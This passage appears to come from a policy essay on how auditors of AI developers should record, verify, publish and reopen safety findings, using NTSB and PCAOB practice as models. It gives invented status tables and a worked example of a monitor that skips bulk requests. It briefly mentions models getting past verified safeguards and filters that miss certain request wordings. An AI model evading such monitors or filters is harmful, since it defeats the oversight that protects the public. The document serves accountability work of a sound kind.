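Under the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, an airline that plans to retrain its pilots as recommended has given an "acceptable response", but the recommendation stays open. The NTSB closes it with "acceptable action" only after the airline reports that the training is complete. If the airline takes too long, the NTSB can change the label to "Open, Unacceptable Response", so readers can tell a stalled plan from one that is progressing.

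An AI register should be stricter than the NTSB's definitions. The NTSB's "acceptable action" depends on what the recipient reports, and the definition doesn't require anyone to inspect the result. The hypothetical developer's mistaken report that its release tool covered every release would probably have qualified. The NTSB's definition of an acceptable plan also doesn't mention dates. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) uses similar labels but expects a written timetable, according to the definitions that J. J. Keller reprints.

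Good closure labels are little help if all closures are counted together. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its list of most wanted safety improvements. It closed six because the recipients had acted acceptably, one because the recipient's action was unacceptable, and one because a newer recommendation, which was still open, had replaced it. The replaced recommendation's number dates it to 2004, so counting from the new one would miss 15 years of waiting. In an AI register, a superseding finding should keep the original finding's date.

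The developer can change a status to "reported fixed", but only whoever checked the fix should be able to change it to "verified closed". Risk acceptance needs approval from someone senior enough to answer for any harm. The acceptance should expire, perhaps at the next major release, because a gap that was tolerable in one model may be dangerous in a more capable one.

The set of statuses doesn't include closure on plan. If a special check isn't worth the money, as with the committee minutes, the auditor can stop following up and leave the finding at "reported fixed", with a note that next year's audit will look at it. This takes no extra work and doesn't mislead anyone. The board's copy can report only the number of such findings, to keep the list short. Conditional closure doesn't need its own status either, because it is "open with accepted plan" combined with a certificate or other permission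 that ends on a set date.

### Unverified fixes in the audit report

An auditor's overall conclusion describes the developer as it is now, so the auditor shouldn't count a fix that nobody has checked, but can count an interim safeguard after testing it. For example, if the developer has cut internet access until its new stop control passes the drills, the auditor can report that the gap remains open but that the likely harm is smaller for now.

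A few minor unverified fixes needn't change the audit's conclusion, but the conclusion should mention any serious one, for example: "The developer follows its safety framework, except that it has not shown that it can stop a training run within 30 minutes." An auditor who mentioned this only in an appendix would leave most readers with the wrong impression. If the unverified fix concerns something the other tests relied on, such as the access logs, the auditor shouldn't give a positive conclusion at all.

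Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summarised or redacted reports while giving the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A public summary could include a table like this one, again for an invented developer with 40 findings.

| Status | Findings | Serious findings | Age of oldest, in months | Past the first agreed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open without plan | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
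| Open with accepted plan | 14 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Reported fixed, awaiting verification | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Verified closed | 10 | 4 | n/a | n/a |
| Risk accepted | 2 | 0 | 14 | n/a |
| Superseded | 1 | 0 | n/a | n/a |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had responded to 36 of the 40 findings, or 90%. But an outsider has verified only 10 fixes, or 25%. Another 29 findings still count as open. Six of these are serious, and nine are past the first date the developer agreed to. Lateness is measured from that first date because a developer that had received three extensions would otherwise appear to be on time.

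Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) discusses a sharp drop in the most serious deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found at the four largest accounting firms. It puts the odds of such a drop occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have changed their methods or become more lenient, and the article criticizes the PCAOB for not explaining which. An AI auditor should therefore publish how many fixes it retested, by what methods, and whether those methods have changed since last year.

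The public summary can leave out anything that would help an attacker, such as the route that a filter misses or the wording of requests that get past it. Even a category can reveal too much, because an attacker who read that there was one serious open finding on biological safeguards would learn that those safeguards were worth testing. The developer could list that finding under "misuse" until the fix passes its test, then publish more. Each redaction needs a review date, or it will tend to become permanent. The auditor should also state whether any redacted material would change a reader's view of the conclusion. Illinois requires developers to publish each audit report only once, so updating the table would be voluntary.

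### The case for keeping findings private

Developers have good reasons to want more privacy. Published details can help attackers and competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour outside audits, agree that many details should stay confidential and that outsiders often need an expert to interpret them. Staff may also tell auditors less if they expect their words to be published or used in a lawsuit. Publication could also make a developer with a thorough auditor look worse than one with a lax auditor.

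The risk from attackers and competitors is a reason to redact details, but a much weaker reason to hide how many fixes are overdue. Unfair comparison between developers is a problem, but it would shrink if they all published the same table along with the auditor's methods.

The worry about candour is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That discourages open refusals but does little about an engineer who doesn't volunteer information. Another approach, which US law has applied to accounting firms since 2002, is to keep findings private if they are fixed promptly.

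### The PCAOB's twelve-month rule

When the PCAOB inspects an accounting firm, it publishes the faults it found in particular audits. It initially withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls, the systems meant to keep all of its audits sound. Under Rule 4009, in the PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*, the firm has 12 months from the final report to show that it has remedied the defects. PCAOB staff review the evidence and the board decides. If the board isn't satisfied, it publishes the criticisms, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to review the decision. If the firm submits nothing, the criticisms become public when the 12 months end.

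Publishing criticism by default is a good design for AI in one important respect, because the firm has to act to keep the criticism private. By contrast, when an auditor closes a finding on the basis of a remediation plan, the finding stays closed even if the developer reports nothing further.

The PCAOB can treat a criticism as remedied, and so keep it private, before the firm has fully fixed the problem. Its *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* (2013) explains that a favourable decision reflects "substantial, good faith progress". A firm can get one even if later inspections find the same kind of deficiency, as long as its efforts were strong. For fixes that can't be completed within 12 months, the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) lets staff give weight to a project plan with milestones if the firm has also taken real steps, such as committing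 resources.

PCAOB staff look for evidence when they assess remediation. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* covers 34 firms. Its examples of unsatisfactory efforts include an unsupported claim that "all staff exercise due professional care", a course that only two of seven quality reviewers attended, and a new planning policy that most audits didn't meet. Firms were far more likely to satisfy the board on a first criticism than on a repeated one. This suggests an AI auditor should ask for more than another round of training when a gap recurs.

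The rule can work slowly, as it did with EY, one of the four largest firms. The PCAOB criticised EY's controls over staff disclosure of financial holdings, which are meant to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. EY's own checks had found that 46% of sampled managers failed to report some financial relationships in 2018, 32% in 2019 and 26% in 2020. The PCAOB raised the problem in all three years' inspections but published the 2020 criticism only in March 2025 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*). Deloitte had trouble in the same area four times in a row. EY's figures were improving, so the private pressure may have helped, but the threat of publication didn't get the problem fixed within a year.

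One reason may be that publication comes so late. The board has taken between four months and three years after the 12-month deadline to reach a decision, according to slides that PCAOB staff prepared in summer 2026. In the slides' example, a fault in audits of 2024 accounts appears in a report dated March 2026, and the firm has until March 2027 to fix it. At its past pace, the board would decide sometime between July 2027, 31 months after the end of the audited year, and 2030. The staff propose a target of four to nine months after the deadline, but the board had not approved the slides when the PCAOB (2026) posted them in August.

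Outsiders also can't easily judge how often the rule works, because a criticism that a firm fixes in time never becomes public. The PCAOB can publish general reports that don't name firms, and an AI version of the rule should require anonymized totals from the start.

Publication seems to affect what firms do. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports and found that the number of deficiencies disclosed affected whether smaller US firms gave up their PCAOB registration. That could be a good result if the weakest auditors left. In a voluntary AI scheme, though, a developer facing publication could stop commissioning audits.

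Critics think the rule keeps too much private. In a May 2026 letter, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) and nine other organisations objected to a PCAOB proposal to focus inspections on quality-control systems rather than individual audits. They argued that firms would probably fix quality-control defects within the private period, leaving investors with no meaningful information. That is probably too pessimistic, because the staff's later slides still include reviews of individual audits, and serious faults in those audits would become public. But the organisations identified a real weakness in keeping repaired defects private, because an investor choosing between two firms would want to know that one had needed ten repairs, even if all ten succeeded.

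Twelve months is too long for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, so three new models could come out before the deadline. For serious findings, a private period that ends at the next major release or after three months, whichever comes first, would fit better. The developer should have to pass verification by then, not just show good progress. The public table would list the finding throughout, with only the details kept private.

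Publishing the details could also hurt the public more than the developer. If a developer misses the date for repairing its biological weapons filter, for example, a description of the flaw would help people get around it. The auditor could instead publish the developer's name, the general type of safeguard and the missed date, and withhold the rest until the fix works.

### When a date passes

If a due date passes without a report that the fix is complete, the finding should automatically return to "open without plan". The owner then has to explain the delay, propose a new date and show that the interim safeguard still works. If an auditor has to change the status manually, a busy or friendly one may wait a few weeks to see whether the fix is completed.

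If an AI developer misses the date for fixing a serious finding, its board should hear about it within days. Any permission that depended on the fix should also end, as a US defence contractor's conditional certification does on day 180. The developer could lose a certificate or have to hold back a release. If it misses a second date, the auditor should tell the regulator, if there is one, and publish the missed dates. Audit contracts usually require confidentiality, so the auditor and developer have to agree on these disclosures before the audit starts.

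Some delays are good, such as when a team runs late because its own testing exposed a flaw. A harsh penalty would encourage the team to report the fix as complete before it is ready. The auditor can reduce that temptation by also treating a failed verification after the due date as a missed date, so that the team gains nothing by reporting too early. The auditor can also grant an extension if the developer asks before the due date and explains what it has learned, while the original date stays on the register.

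Tracking should continue after publication. The PCAOB's staff consider only what a firm did within its 12-month remediation period, and the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* says that publication doesn't signify anything about later efforts. So a reader in March 2025 couldn't tell from the EY report whether the problem still existed. An AI developer that finishes a fix late should be able to have it verified and the public table updated, which also gives the developer a reason to finish.

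### When a closed finding should reopen

Even verified closure shouldn't be permanent. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when their conditions no longer hold. A certificate would list the version and settings tested, how people access the model, and which changes would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

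Small changes can undo a fix surprisingly often. If a developer makes 50 changes a year to a system and each has a 2% chance of breaking a particular fix, the chance that the fix survives the year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Event | Example | Findings to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A more capable model replaces the one that the auditor tested | Those about refusals, misuse filters and sandboxes |
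| Wider access | A model for staff becomes public, or gains the ability to browse the web | Those about monitoring, and any fix tested with fewer users or tools |
| Incident | A model gets past a safeguard that the auditor had verified | Those about that safeguard, and others with the same cause |
| Changed safeguard | The developer loosens a filter after customers complain | Every finding whose verification relied on that filter |

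A finding should go back to "reported fixed, awaiting verification" after a new model, wider access or a changed safeguard, because none of these proves that the fix has failed. If the fix fails in an incident, the finding should instead go back to "open without plan". A rewritten safety framework should also prompt a review.

The hard part is deciding how big a change must be to reopen a finding. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for recertification. If every update reopened every finding, the auditor would never finish and the developer would stop reporting updates. When closing a finding, the auditor can record the limits within which the closure holds, for example "valid for up to 500 customers", while everyone still remembers what the test covered. Automated tests can handle most small updates.

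A list of events isn't enough, because a safeguard can weaken even if the developer changes nothing. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about a model's behaviour as the quickest to decay, partly because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. Verification of a fix to a misuse filter might therefore expire after three months, and verification of a fix to the rules for approving releases after a year.

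### One finding over twelve months

Suppose a developer's policy requires its monitoring system to scan every request for signs of a cyberattack. An auditor finds that the system skips requests that business customers submit in bulk for overnight processing. The auditor considers the finding serious.

| Date | What happens | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The auditor records the finding | Open without plan |
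| 9 February | The auditor accepts a schedule to scan all bulk requests by 31 May; until the fix passes its test, only 50 vetted customers can use the bulk service | Open with accepted plan |
| 31 May | The scanner covers only half of the requests, because it needs more computing power than the team expected | Open without plan |
| 4 June | The board hears about the missed date, and the developer holds back its June release | Open without plan |
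| 16 June | The auditor confirms that the 50-customer limit still works and accepts a new date of 31 July | Open with accepted plan |
| 28 July | The developer reports that the scanner covers everything | Reported fixed, awaiting verification |
| 20 August | The auditor sends 300 new test requests through the bulk service, and the scanner flags them all | Verified closed, for up to 500 customers |
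| 15 October | The developer opens the service to 20,000 customers | Reported fixed, awaiting verification |
| 10 November | In a retest, the scanner falls behind at busy times and misses 24 of 300 requests | Open without plan |
| 2 December | The developer reports that it has added enough computing power | Reported fixed, awaiting verification |
| 11 January | The auditor repeats the test at busy times, and the scanner flags every request | Verified closed, for up to 20,000 customers |

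The public table for 30 June would list this as one serious finding, more than five months old and past its first agreed date, with an accepted plan. An attacker couldn't learn from that entry that the bulk service was the weak point.

If the auditor had closed the finding on plan on 9 February, the register would have listed it as closed for the 336 days up to the following 11 January. Even if the developer had done the same work on the same dates, the gap would have existed for 217 of those days. The last 48 of those 217 days were easy to avoid, because the developer knew in advance that it would open the service to 20,000 customers and could have asked for a retest at that volume first.
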